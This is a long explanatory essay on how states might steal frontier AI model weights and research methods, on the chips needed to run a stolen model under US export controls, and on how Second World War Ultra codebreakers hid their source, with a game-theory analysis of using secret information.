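A company that limits the traffic leaving its model servers gives its staff more time to notice and stop an unusual transfer. They would have almost no chance to react at 10 gigabits per second, but at 1 megabit per second the company might release a better model before the thief had finished copying the weights. RAND's security level 4 calls for enforcing these limits in hardware because RAND assumes that states can defeat software protections.

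The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about these limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and barely disrupt normal work, while others thought they would do little good and cause serious disruption. One difficulty is that a commercial model has to send answers to its customers. A limit of 100 megabits per second allows about 3,000 answers of 4,000 characters each second, or 270 million a day, which may be too few for the most popular services. A secret AI adviser that serves a few hundred officials sends out very little text, so its owner could set the limit much lower. The limit wouldn't stop someone from carrying a storage drive out of the building, which is why level 5 also has strict rules about taking data out of the room.

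### Why research methods are harder to guard

Algorithmic insights take up too little space for their size to hinder theft. Two thousand pages of plain text come to about six megabytes, which would pass through the same 100-megabit connection in half a second. A company also can't keep its methods only on a few secure servers, because its researchers need to know them to do their jobs.

In their 2026 extension of the framework, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors for insights, most of which also apply to weights. Five of the six new vectors involve watching staff or getting information from present and former employees. The twenty experts who took part considered human sources the most serious threat. Many of these leaks happen without a spy, because employees reveal information in conference talks and casual conversation. The experts also thought that even amateurs could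 exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. A state might therefore get valuable methods without using its best hackers.

The main defence is *compartmentalisation*, which means dividing secrets into groups and letting each person see only those they need. At level 2 this is an informal habit. At level 3 the company formally defines the compartments, lists who may enter each one and monitors what passes between them. At level 4 it also separates them with encryption, so a planted employee can reach only one. At level 5 nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

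Dividing research into compartments makes it harder, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Level 5 also bans remote work on protected insights, restricts travel and provides for living quarters on site. A coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may show an employee material from a compartment they aren't allowed to enter. Level 4 therefore forbids AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems, which would burden a company that relies on them.

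Experts agreed on the need for compartments but not on how far a company should go. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that expensive physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, were worthwhile. Most from intelligence agencies thought them essential against states. The intelligence experts may know of attacks that never became public, but they may also be accustomed to employers that can put secrecy ahead of productivity.

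### The public record

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a frontier model. However, RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the best of their time. Meta's language model appeared online in March 2023, and in January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that came close to GPT-4. Both leaks became known because the files became public. A state that stole a model for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

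The best-documented theft of AI secrets involved chips and data centres rather than a model. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of Google's confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described the company's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. Meanwhile, Ding discussed a senior job with one Chinese company and began founding another. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The FBI called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

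In August, however, the judge threw out all seven espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that in October the US government sanctioned Ding's company, as well as the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three entities linked to it.

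It is unclear whether any rival gained from this theft. At the trial, Ding's lawyer said that Ding had never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*). But the case shows how much an insider can take, even from a company as rich as Google. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), yet Ding copied files for about a year, and prosecutors did not bring charges until March 2024, 22 months after the copying began. An employee with training and help from an intelligence service would probably do better.

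Outsiders have also stolen secrets from technology companies. According to Ladish, Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers who may have been mostly teenagers, broke into the chipmaker Nvidia in 2022 and took source code and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees. The group also stole source code from Microsoft. It got in by deceiving people and didn't need any secret software flaws. These thefts show that even companies at the centre of the AI industry can lose secrets to attackers much weaker than a state, although no AI models were stolen.

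### What the silence shows

The lack of a confirmed state theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that a state has stolen a frontier model at 50%. Hearing of no theft should lower that estimate to about 17% if the public would hear about 80% of such thefts, but only to about 47% if the public would hear about 10% of them.

The second assumption seems closer to the truth. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew about had never become public. RAND also notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. Ladish similarly points out that most of the targets listed in leaked US National Security Agency (NSA) records never appeared in public reports of attacks. Even when investigators catch a thief, they may be unable to prove that a government was involved, as in Ding's case.

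The behaviour of Chinese AI companies is better evidence. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six of them of large-scale distillation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies described distillation as central to the companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. A company that had the weights of the latest Claude or GPT model would have little reason to buy millions of its answers through false accounts, so these companies probably don't have the weights.

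Chinese intelligence services might still have the weights. A service that stole a model could use it for its own analysis and keep it from domestic companies, because a commercial product that behaved too much like the original could expose the theft. It would also have good reason to let the companies keep distilling, since a sudden stop would look suspicious.

### How well AI companies protect their secrets

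Outsiders find it hard to judge a laboratory's security, partly because laboratories can't responsibly publish every detail of their defences. In February 2024, Ladish guessed that most laboratories were between security levels 2 and 3, which would stop most opportunistic attackers but not a moderately well-funded state operation. That guess is almost three years old, and even at the time companies had begun to improve their security. Anthropic's security team, for example, had grown from two part-time people in 2022 to a few dozen.

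In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that most frontier developers might already be taking the measures that levels 1 and 2 require for insights. They thought developers could probably start on level 3 straight away, but that does not mean they had reached it. In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model partly to improve security, so it evidently thought its defences could be better. Some laboratories may be well ahead of others, but none of this suggests that they could keep out a determined state.

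RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible". Developers would first need new hardware that could run a model for customers without exposing its weights, and would probably need help from national security agencies. Ladish understood RAND's work to imply that some of the necessary research could take up to five years, and guessed that the whole effort would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. The 2026 study gives no date for level 5, but says that secure facilities can take years to build, and that staff vetting and separate supply chains also need investment well in advance. A company that started in December 2026 and needed five years would reach level 5 at the end of 2031, long after its current models had become obsolete.

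A company that spent a third of its budget on security would also fall behind competitors that didn't. Ladish thinks companies have enough commercial reason to reach level 3, and perhaps level 4, but that level 5 will probably need government involvement. A government that wants a secret adviser has no customers to serve, so it can keep the model on an isolated network, but this doesn't protect the developer's copy.

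### Can any defence stop a determined state?

There are good reasons to think a strong state will eventually steal the weights or research methods it wants. RAND believed that standard products and methods could not protect an internet-connected system from such a state. A laboratory depends on much software and equipment from other companies, and each supplier is another possible way in. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the designs and other intellectual property behind the F-35 fighter, and according to Ladish, China stole many of the plans by first breaking into less secure contractors. American intelligence agencies have also lost some of their secrets. Some of RAND's experts concluded that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the strongest states.

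Other experts thought the level 3 measures would be enough against every attacker. This wide range of opinion shows how little anyone can say confidently about the top levels. Neither side can easily prove its case, because the most useful evidence is secret.

But a defence can be useful even if it eventually fails. Ladish, who thinks leading states can break into almost any target, also points out that doing so is expensive and that they have to choose their targets. If a laboratory moves from level 3 to level 4, a state has to attack it with one of the few operations it can run at the highest priority, instead of one of its hundred or so standard ones, and it can't use that operation against another target.

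Delaying theft is especially valuable for AI because models go out of date quickly. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. If a laboratory can protect one of those closed models from theft for three months, it has kept most of the lead that the model could give. A model withheld from sale may stay ahead for longer, so its owner would need to protect it for longer.

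This argument has a serious weakness, because an intruder who takes a year to get in leaves with the newest model on the servers that day. If nobody notices, the intruder can stay and take the next one as well. Delay therefore protects a series of models only until the first successful break-in. After that, the owner's lead depends on finding the intruder.

### What the thief still has a year later

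A stolen model stays as capable as it was when stolen, while the leader's newer models improve. If a rival steals the leader's current AI adviser in January, and later models gain two points a month on some test of strategic skill, the stolen copy will be 24 points behind by the following January. To keep up, the rival has to steal a newer model or improve its copy.

Stolen research methods can stay useful for longer than stolen weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make it more helpful. A rival that stole this method before its inventors published it could have used it to improve each language model it built afterwards, although the theft would not have given it a working model.

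Stealing research methods can greatly reduce the computing power a rival needs. At the historical rate of progress in algorithms, a rival that had missed a full year of advances and then stole them all could train its next model with about a third of the computing power it would otherwise need. The real reduction would be smaller, because any rival would already have some of those advances.

The two kinds of theft overlap, however, because an expert who examines stolen weights can work out some of the methods used to produce them. The rival can also train its next model to imitate the stolen one, using the full output probabilities that paying customers don't get.

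Whether stolen weights or stolen research methods are worth more to a rival depends on what it already has. A country with a large AI industry can use a new training method immediately, and may gain more from it over several years than from a single model. A small state with enough chips to run a stolen model, but not enough to train one, would gain far more from the weights. Its best use for a stolen training method might be to sell it to a larger state.

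## The computing power an advisory system needs, and what chip controls can stop

A copied model is useless without suitable chips to run it on. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and the US government limits who may buy them, mainly to hold back China. These limits make it harder to train a frontier model, but they hinder a rival that has already copied one much less, because a government can run an AI adviser for its senior staff on a few dozen chips.

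### Training a model, serving the public and advising one government

For each token a model reads or writes, it does about two arithmetic operations per active weight. In training it does about six. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion weights are active for any one token. If Moonshot trained it on 50 trillion tokens, which is only a guess, the main training run took

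6 × 104 billion × 50 trillion ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip can do up to about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Developers usually get less than half of that. At 40% of the maximum, the run would take 10,000 H200s three months. Experiments and reinforcement learning would need additional computing time.

A popular chatbot also needs a lot of chips. If 100 million people each use 10,000 tokens a day, they use a trillion tokens a day in total. Fifty government analysts who each use two million tokens a day, which is heavy use, need only 100 million tokens a day in total.

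| Job | Amount of text | Rough number of H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model like Kimi K3 | 50 trillion tokens, once | 10,000 for three months |
| Serve 100 million people | 1 trillion tokens a day | 24,000, at a tenth of their top speed |
| Advise fifty analysts | 100 million tokens a day | 16 |

### Two servers for fifty analysts

The last figure in the table depends mostly on memory. Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes when stored at 4 bits per weight. An H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so ten of them have just enough memory for the weights. The file Moonshot published is slightly larger, at about 1.56 terabytes according to Thunder Compute, a company that rents out chips, so it needs twelve. Nvidia's customers usually buy these chips in servers of eight. Two servers have almost 2.3 terabytes of memory, which leaves about 700 gigabytes for the documents and conversations the model is working on.

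The servers also have to be fast enough. Spread over a whole day, the analysts' work comes to

50 × 2,000,000 ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 1,160 tokens a second.

Fifty analysts who each use two million tokens a day need an average of 1,160 tokens a second, or about 3,500 if they all work the same eight hours and leave nothing to run overnight. The average rate would take only a quarter of one H200's top arithmetic speed, but reading from memory is slower. The chips have to read weights from memory before the model can write the next token, and 16 H200s can read the full set about 49 times a second. Each pass adds one token to every answer in progress, so with 50 answers under way the limit is about 2,500 tokens a second, and a real system might manage half of that. However, most of an analyst's two million tokens are documents for the model to read, and it can read in bulk much faster than it writes.

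Published speeds suggest that two servers are enough. The developers of vLLM, a program for running models, tested Kimi K3 on Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. Each user got 118 tokens a second, so ten users at that speed would already exceed 1,160 tokens a second. The speed per user rose to 370 when a small helper model guessed the next few tokens for Kimi K3 to check. H200s would be slower, partly because they have to convert 4-bit weights before calculating with them. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that each of its eight-chip servers wrote 14,800 tokens a second with a model that had 37 billion active weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 times as many, which suggests about 5,300 tokens a second per server, or 660 per chip. DeepSeek had highly skilled engineers and a large cluster full of customers, so a government with a few servers might get 200 per chip. Even then, two servers would write 3,200 tokens a second.

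The price is harder to estimate. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, found that servers from Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 in trade statistics, and took this as a sign that many of them contained AI chips. The table below uses that price range and assumes each server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, before cooling.

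| Installation | Servers | Chips | Price | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for fifty analysts | 2 | 16 | $0.7–0.9 million | 20 kW |
| With room for busy hours and breakdowns | 4 | 32 | $1.4–1.8 million | 40 kW |
| Moonshot's advice for commercial use | 8 | 64 | $2.8–3.6 million | 80 kW |

The last row is based on a report from Northflank, a cloud company, that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for commercial services but has not published a minimum. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic spends enough to buy the four-server system about every 24 minutes.

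A secret frontier model might be much larger than Kimi K3. With ten trillion weights at 4 bits each, it would take up five terabytes. A rival would need 36 H200s to hold it and probably only six servers, with 48 chips in total, to run it comfortably.

### American chip rules in late 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but has loosened and tightened the rules several times. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began to consider licences for the H200 case by case. Under the conditions in Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received, the buyer has to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely, and an outside laboratory has to test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

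Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $400,000 per server, that would be about 6,000 servers, enough for 1,500 of the four-server advisers. Nvidia announced in mid-November that it had stopped these shipments and had no current plans to resume them, but the chips already delivered are still in China. If the Chinese government wants 32 of them for an AI adviser, it can get them from a domestic company.

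Chinese companies have also legally rented Nvidia chips in other countries. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), was mapping these arrangements after the release of Kimi K3 drew attention to them. A new rule took effect on 19 November. Its stated aim is to undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to *train* advanced models on American chips (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on.

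The rule's main threshold is far above what an AI adviser needs. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to companies from countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A chip's rating is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation:

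990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 for one H200.

The threshold is therefore about 760 H200s, and sixteen would use up 2% of it. Separate bans on particular buyers still apply. The rule also adds up the computing power of linked data centres, so a small customer might need to avoid a company that already serves large Chinese customers. A government would be reluctant to run a stolen model in a rented data centre anyway, because the operator might notice. It would do better to buy or smuggle its own servers.

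The same rule removed an export control that applied directly to model weights. The Biden administration created this control in January 2025, but four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the regulation containing it. The control might have stopped an American company from sending a closed model's weights to a poorly secured foreign data centre, where they would be easier to steal, but it could not have stopped a spy.

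Some gaps remain for large customers too. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the House has passed a bill on remote access, and that Senate proposals would have the Commerce Department track chips and press allies to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers.

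### Smuggled chips and Chinese ones

SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If each eight-chip server uses 12 kilowatts including cooling, that is about 125,000 servers, or a million chips. An advisory system running on four servers would use about one in every 30,000 of them.

The public evidence for smuggling comes from trade statistics. China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending there. Much of the gap arises because China records imports by country of manufacture, while Taiwan records exports by the country it ships them to. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore counts as a Taiwanese import in China's figures but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. Many such servers are ordinary ones that anyone may export, but these rarely cost $400,000,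 so shipments at that price are suspicious. Nanos and colleagues put the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Their larger estimate of 1.5 gigawatts relies partly on private sources, and their firm sells this kind of data. Customs figures also can't separate smuggled chips from the H200s that China bought under licence.

Nvidia no longer denies that smuggling happens. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he added that no company could stop smuggling alone, and denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company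 that rents computing power to Chinese customers. According to Johnson, Megaspeed reportedly made deals worth $12 billion with Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China. American and Singaporean authorities have investigated the company.

The recent crackdown may catch many large shipments. Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. But an adviser needs only about four servers, which fit in a van. Even if the authorities had stopped 99% of the $11 billion trade, the remaining $110 million would have bought about 275 servers, enough for nearly 70 advisers.

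A rival might not need American chips. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that the Chinese company Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Chinese output has probably grown since, but even 200,000 chips would be enough to run thousands of advisers. Sixteen of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips together have about two terabytes of memory, enough to hold Kimi K3. They are slower than H200s, so a government might want 32 for each adviser. A rival that stole the weights of an American model would also have to write software to run it on Huawei's chips, which would probably take good engineers weeks.

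Chip controls can therefore slow a rival that wants to train its own frontier model, which takes tens of thousands of chips, but they can hardly stop a rival that has copied a model from getting the chips to run it. The controls may even push companies further towards running their models abroad. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) summarises the firm's view that Chinese developers may respond to the November rule by doing this while training at home.

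Chip controls can also limit how widely a government uses its adviser. A service running Kimi K3 for as many people as use the Pentagon's GenAI.mil, about 1.7 million, would need between 600 and 2,000 H200s if each person used 20,000 tokens a day, depending on how efficiently engineers ran the chips. A poor or heavily sanctioned state might be able to get 32 chips for its foreign ministry but not 2,000 for its armed forces. That would be a real handicap if Horowitz is right about the value of wide use.

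### When the best advice needs thousands of chips

A government may get better advice by setting thousands of copies of its AI adviser to work on a problem than by asking the adviser one question at a time. In mathematics, Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If strategic advice improves as much with this much computing power, a rival with a copy of the leader's model but only 32 chips could not get the leader's best answers from it.

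Suppose each agent writes 50 tokens a second without a break, so that together they write 500,000. With a model like Kimi K3, this takes about 760 H200s at DeepSeek's level of efficiency, or 2,500 at the lower speed of 200 tokens a second per chip. At $400,000 for eight chips, the servers would cost between $38 million and $125 million. OpenAI's model may well do more arithmetic per token than Kimi K3, and if it does three times as much, these figures would triple. A rival would then need several thousand chips, and export controls could make them hard to get. Even the lowest estimate is right at the threshold in the November rule.

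But a rival with fewer chips can still do the same work more slowly. Running 10,000 agents for 88 hours on 760 chips takes about 67,000 chip-hours, which 32 equally efficient chips could complete in about three months. Strategic work may also need much less computing than a mathematical breakthrough. If a simulated negotiation takes 100,000 tokens, 10,000 of them take a billion. The 32 chips in the four-server system could finish them in 13 to 43 hours, while finishing in one hour would take 420 to 1,400 chips. The delay hardly matters in trade talks that last a year, but in a military crisis the side with more chips could test its opponent's new offer before having to reply.

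The benefits also vary a lot between tasks. Mathematicians can use a computer to check every step of a proof, so 9,999 agents can fail as long as one succeeds. Strategic tasks are most like this when a wrong answer is easy to recognise. Thousands of agents could look for loopholes in a draft treaty, or for ways a sanctioned company might get paid, and a lawyer or banker could check the best few. The agents could also go through a huge archive of intercepted messages, or test supply plans in a simulator that tracks fuel and distances.

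Forecasting gains from the first few extra runs and then hardly at all. Part of a forecast's error is random and differs from run to run, but part of it comes from the model's own mistakes and is the same every time. If a share s of the error variance is common to all runs, the average of n runs has

error variance = original variance × [s + (1 − s) ÷ n].

With s at one half, averaging ten runs cuts the typical error by 26%, and averaging 10,000 cuts it by only 29%. A government would do better to use the extra computing power to find new evidence, or to run a different model that makes different mistakes.

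Simulated negotiations and war games probably fall in between. They can reveal moves the planners hadn't considered and show which plans fail if one assumption is wrong. But the opponent in each game is also a model. If it mistakes a real foreign leader's restraint for weakness, as Claude did with its opponent in one of Payne's simulations, it will repeat the mistake in most of its 10,000 games, and the result will look far more certain than it is. A government could partly correct for this by varying the opponent's goals and character, but it would still have to judge which version was most realistic.

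Any advantage from heavy inference also gets cheaper to copy. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming had fallen by a factor of five to ten per year. If the number of chips needed fell as quickly, a job that takes 2,500 chips today would take 250 to 500 a year later. The real saving in chips would be smaller, because some of the fall in price comes from competition between sellers. The leader can use the same savings to run more agents, but this would help little on tasks such as forecasting.

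### Last year's frontier on a gaming computer

Within about a year of a frontier model's release, a rival may be able to run an equally capable model without data-centre chips. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that a single RTX 5090, an Nvidia gaming chip that cost less than $2,500, could run open-weight models that matched the world's best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI compared the models on four measures, including graduate-level science questions and people's preferences between answers.

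Developers match an older frontier model's scores on a gaming chip by training new, much smaller models rather than shrinking the old one. The new models have at most about 40 billion weights, which take up 20 gigabytes at 4 bits each, and an RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory. A thief who stole a model file as large as Kimi K3's would need about 50 of these chips just to hold it. Gaming chips therefore mainly help a rival that is willing to wait for smaller models to catch up.

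Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The finding also dates from 2025, and a one-year lag may now mean a larger gap in ability. Even so, an embassy could run such a model on a desktop computer with no internet connection, and a state that no chipmaker will sell to could probably buy the hardware second-hand.

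## How acting on better advice can reveal its source

A government benefits from good advice only by acting on it, and its rivals can see what it does. If its navy keeps turning up wherever theirs is weakest, they will look for the reason. Governments that broke enemy codes in the Second World War faced the same dilemma, and their records show how they dealt with it.

Some governments hid their codebreaking so well that their own officials failed to benefit from it. Before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. USCIB's *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a review for an American intelligence board, quotes the congressional committee that investigated the attack, which concluded that the government had cared more about hiding the broken codes than about using the information. As a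 result, many policymakers never saw the most important intelligence on Japan. The British at first passed decrypted messages to officials as reports from secret agents. Some readers guessed the truth, while others threw the reports away as "the worthless product of untrustworthy scoundrels".

### The rules for using Ultra

*Ultra* was the Allied code name for intelligence from the enemy's most secure codes and ciphers, including those of the German Enigma machine. In March 1944, the US War Department issued rules, agreed with the British, for using it in Europe. Commanders had to disguise any action based on Ultra so that it would not reveal the source. They could not attack a specific target that Ultra had revealed unless they had also sent reconnaissance, which gave the enemy another explanation for the attack. "Momentary tactical advantage" did not justify any risk to the source. Orders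 to units that did not know about Ultra could never give the exact time or place of an enemy operation.

Each American field command that received Ultra had an officer who advised on how to use it safely. About 28 people did this job in Europe. Only two were career soldiers, and lawyers were the largest group, according to a report in the NSA's records.

Allied staffs could also credit the information to another source, real or invented, such as a prisoner's interrogation or an agent's report. In the Atlantic, the US Navy sent its commanders at sea estimates of German submarines' positions that seemed to come from direction-finding, which locates a radio by the bearing of its signals. According to USCIB, the Germans concluded that the Allies had developed much better long-range detection equipment.

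Sometimes the Allies could act on Ultra without cover because they were already doing much the same thing. When their aircraft were attacking villages behind the German front every day, commanders could add a village where Ultra had located a German division to the next target list. More often, Ultra helped officers decide which of their many ordinary reports were right, and they could then cite those reports as evidence.

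The Allies did not always hide the source of their information. *Der Fall WICHER*, an internal NSA history by Meyer, describes how the Germans noticed that Allied forces had visited every meeting point of their submarines between 3 and 11 August 1943. If ordinary patrols would have found one meeting in four, the chance of finding five in a row was about one in a thousand. That month, a German agent in the US Navy Department also reported that the Allies were reading orders to submarines. The German navy considered the possibility but preferred to blame radar and treason.

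### Midway, Yamamoto and Coventry

A wartime security order, which the NSA later declassified, lists four main ways the secret could leak: intelligence summaries, weak ciphers, written orders and careless radio talk. All four involve what staff wrote or said, and the most famous American leak did too.

On 7 June 1942, just after American carriers defeated a Japanese fleet near Midway Atoll, the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the US Navy had known of the Japanese plan in advance. The article didn't mention codebreaking, but it listed the Japanese ships almost exactly as Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, had listed them in a secret message a week earlier. It repeated the message's spelling mistakes, according to HistoryNet. Prados (2017) traces the list to Stanley Johnston, a reporter who had travelled home on a navy transport with officers who saw the fleet's messages.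 Johnston told the navy that the names came from a note on a table.

President Roosevelt wanted action against the newspaper. But a trial would have kept the story in the news, and the navy would have had to discuss its codebreaking to explain what harm the article had done. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the navy, refused to let intelligence officers testify, and the grand jury declined to indict anyone. By then, Time reported, scores of people in Washington had a good idea what the secret was.

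Japan apparently never found out that Americans had cracked its naval code, even though a 1942 Tribune story implied it. Rosenberg-Douglas (2017), in *1942 Tribune story implied Americans cracked Japanese code*, quotes the historian Elliot Carlson, who found no connection between the story and later changes to the code. The Japanese changed parts of the code every few months but kept the basic system throughout the war. Carlson argues that they would have replaced it completely if they had known.

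In April 1943, the Americans took a similar risk deliberately. They had learned from decrypted messages the itinerary for an upcoming flight by Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the commander of the Japanese fleet, to bases in the Solomon Islands. Nimitz knew that an ambush might lead Japan to change its code, but decided the risk was worth taking because Japan had no replacement of equal stature. According to HistoryNet, he helped invent a story that Australian coastwatchers had reported the flight, and asked for every effort to make the attack "appear fortuitous".

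American fighters shot down Yamamoto's plane on 18 April. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Operation Vengeance* recounts that their pilots had heard the coastwatcher story too, but soon worked out that the information came from intercepted messages. Japan concealed the death for a month, and the American public learned of it only from the Japanese announcement, according to the South Pacific WWII Museum. In September 1945, after the war, newspapers explained the role of codebreaking in reports such as N.Z. Press Association's *Yamamoto's End*.

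Winston Churchill almost certainly did not knowingly let German bombers destroy Coventry on 14 November 1940 to hide that Britain could read Enigma, although this is the best-known story about protecting Ultra. Decrypts on 12 November showed that a major raid called Moonlight Sonata was coming, but the International Churchill Society (2013) explains that they contained no clue to its target. Another decrypt that day mentioned a raid on Coventry, Wolverhampton and Birmingham, but nobody connected it with Moonlight Sonata, and the Air Ministry went on expecting an attack on London.

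Churchill never faced the choice that the story describes. The story depends heavily on the former intelligence officer F. W. Winterbotham, who claimed to have telephoned a warning to Downing Street on the afternoon of the raid. According to the International Churchill Society, R. V. Jones, a government scientist who received the same decrypts, said that no such message existed. Ghost Bombers, a detailed study of the episode, found that the Ultra report on that night's raid contained the words "No details of target yet available" and that Britain had strengthened Coventry's defences. In *Ultra and Coventy* (1994), a post to an internet mailing list, smb quotes the historian David Kahn, who called the story "pure myth" and cited the official history of British intelligence.

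### What a secret is worth if using it gives it away

In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out the mathematics of this dilemma in research for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. They studied *repeated games with incomplete information*, in which two opponents meet repeatedly and only one knows which game they are playing.

The standard example can be told as a story about two ports. The rival has a north port and a south port, and one of them is weak. The leader knows which one, but the rival thinks each is equally likely. Every day the leader raids one port and the rival guards one. The leader earns 1 point for raiding the weak port while the rival is guarding the other, and nothing otherwise. The rival sees which port the leader raids but not what the raid achieves.

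| Leader's choice | North weak, rival guards south | North weak, rival guards north | South weak, rival guards south | South weak, rival guards north |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raid north | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raid south | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the contest lasts one day, the leader should raid the weak port. The rival can only guess which port to guard, so the leader earns 1/2 on average.

If the contest goes on forever and the leader raids the weak port every day, the rival learns from the first raid which port to guard. The leader earns 1/2 on the first day and nothing afterwards, so its average daily payoff over n days is 1/(2n), which approaches zero as n grows.

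The leader could instead ignore what it knows and choose a port at random each day. Half its raids would hit the weak port, which would be unguarded half of those times, so the leader would earn an average of 1/4 a day for as long as the contest lasted. In a long contest, ignoring the secret is therefore much better than using it openly. Aumann and Maschler's theorem shows that in this example no plan can earn more than 1/4 a day in the long run.

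The theorem covers any contest of this kind in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Let p be the probability that the rival gives to the north port being weak, and let u(p) be what the leader could earn per day if it knew no more than the rival. In the example,

u(p) = p × (1 − p),

which is 1/4 when p is one half. The theorem says that the leader's best long-run average is the smallest *concave* function that is nowhere below u. A concave function has no dips: a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes above the graph. To find the function, imagine stretching a string tightly over the top of the graph of u. In the ports example the graph is a single smooth hump, so the string lies flat against it and the secret adds nothing.

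If the graph has a dip, the string bridges it, and the leader gains by revealing part of what it knows. In another standard example, u is 0 when the rival thinks both possibilities equally likely and 0 when it is certain of the truth, but 1 when it thinks one possibility three times as likely as the other. The leader can earn 1 a day by making an opening move that points to the truth with 75% probability and to the wrong answer otherwise, and then revealing nothing more. The rival is left 75% confident in the answer the move pointed to. Hiding everything or revealing everything would earn the leader 0.

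Real decisions vary in importance. Suppose one day in the ports example is worth x ordinary days and is followed by m ordinary days. If the leader uses the secret on the big day, it earns x/2 instead of x/4, but loses the 1/4 it could have earned on each remaining day. Using the secret is better than ignoring it if x is greater than m, meaning the big day matters more than all the remaining days together. Nimitz made roughly this judgement about Yamamoto. A secret that will soon become useless anyway is also worth using, because m is small.

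### Why AI advice is easier to hide than a broken code

A broken code is like the weak port because the enemy can protect itself once it learns the secret, in this case by changing the code. An AI adviser, however, can work out something new for every problem. Suppose the weak port changed at random each night and the adviser found the new one every morning. The rival could not infer today's target from yesterday's raid, so the leader could earn 1/2 a day indefinitely. Even if the rival knew all about the adviser, it would not know which port to guard.

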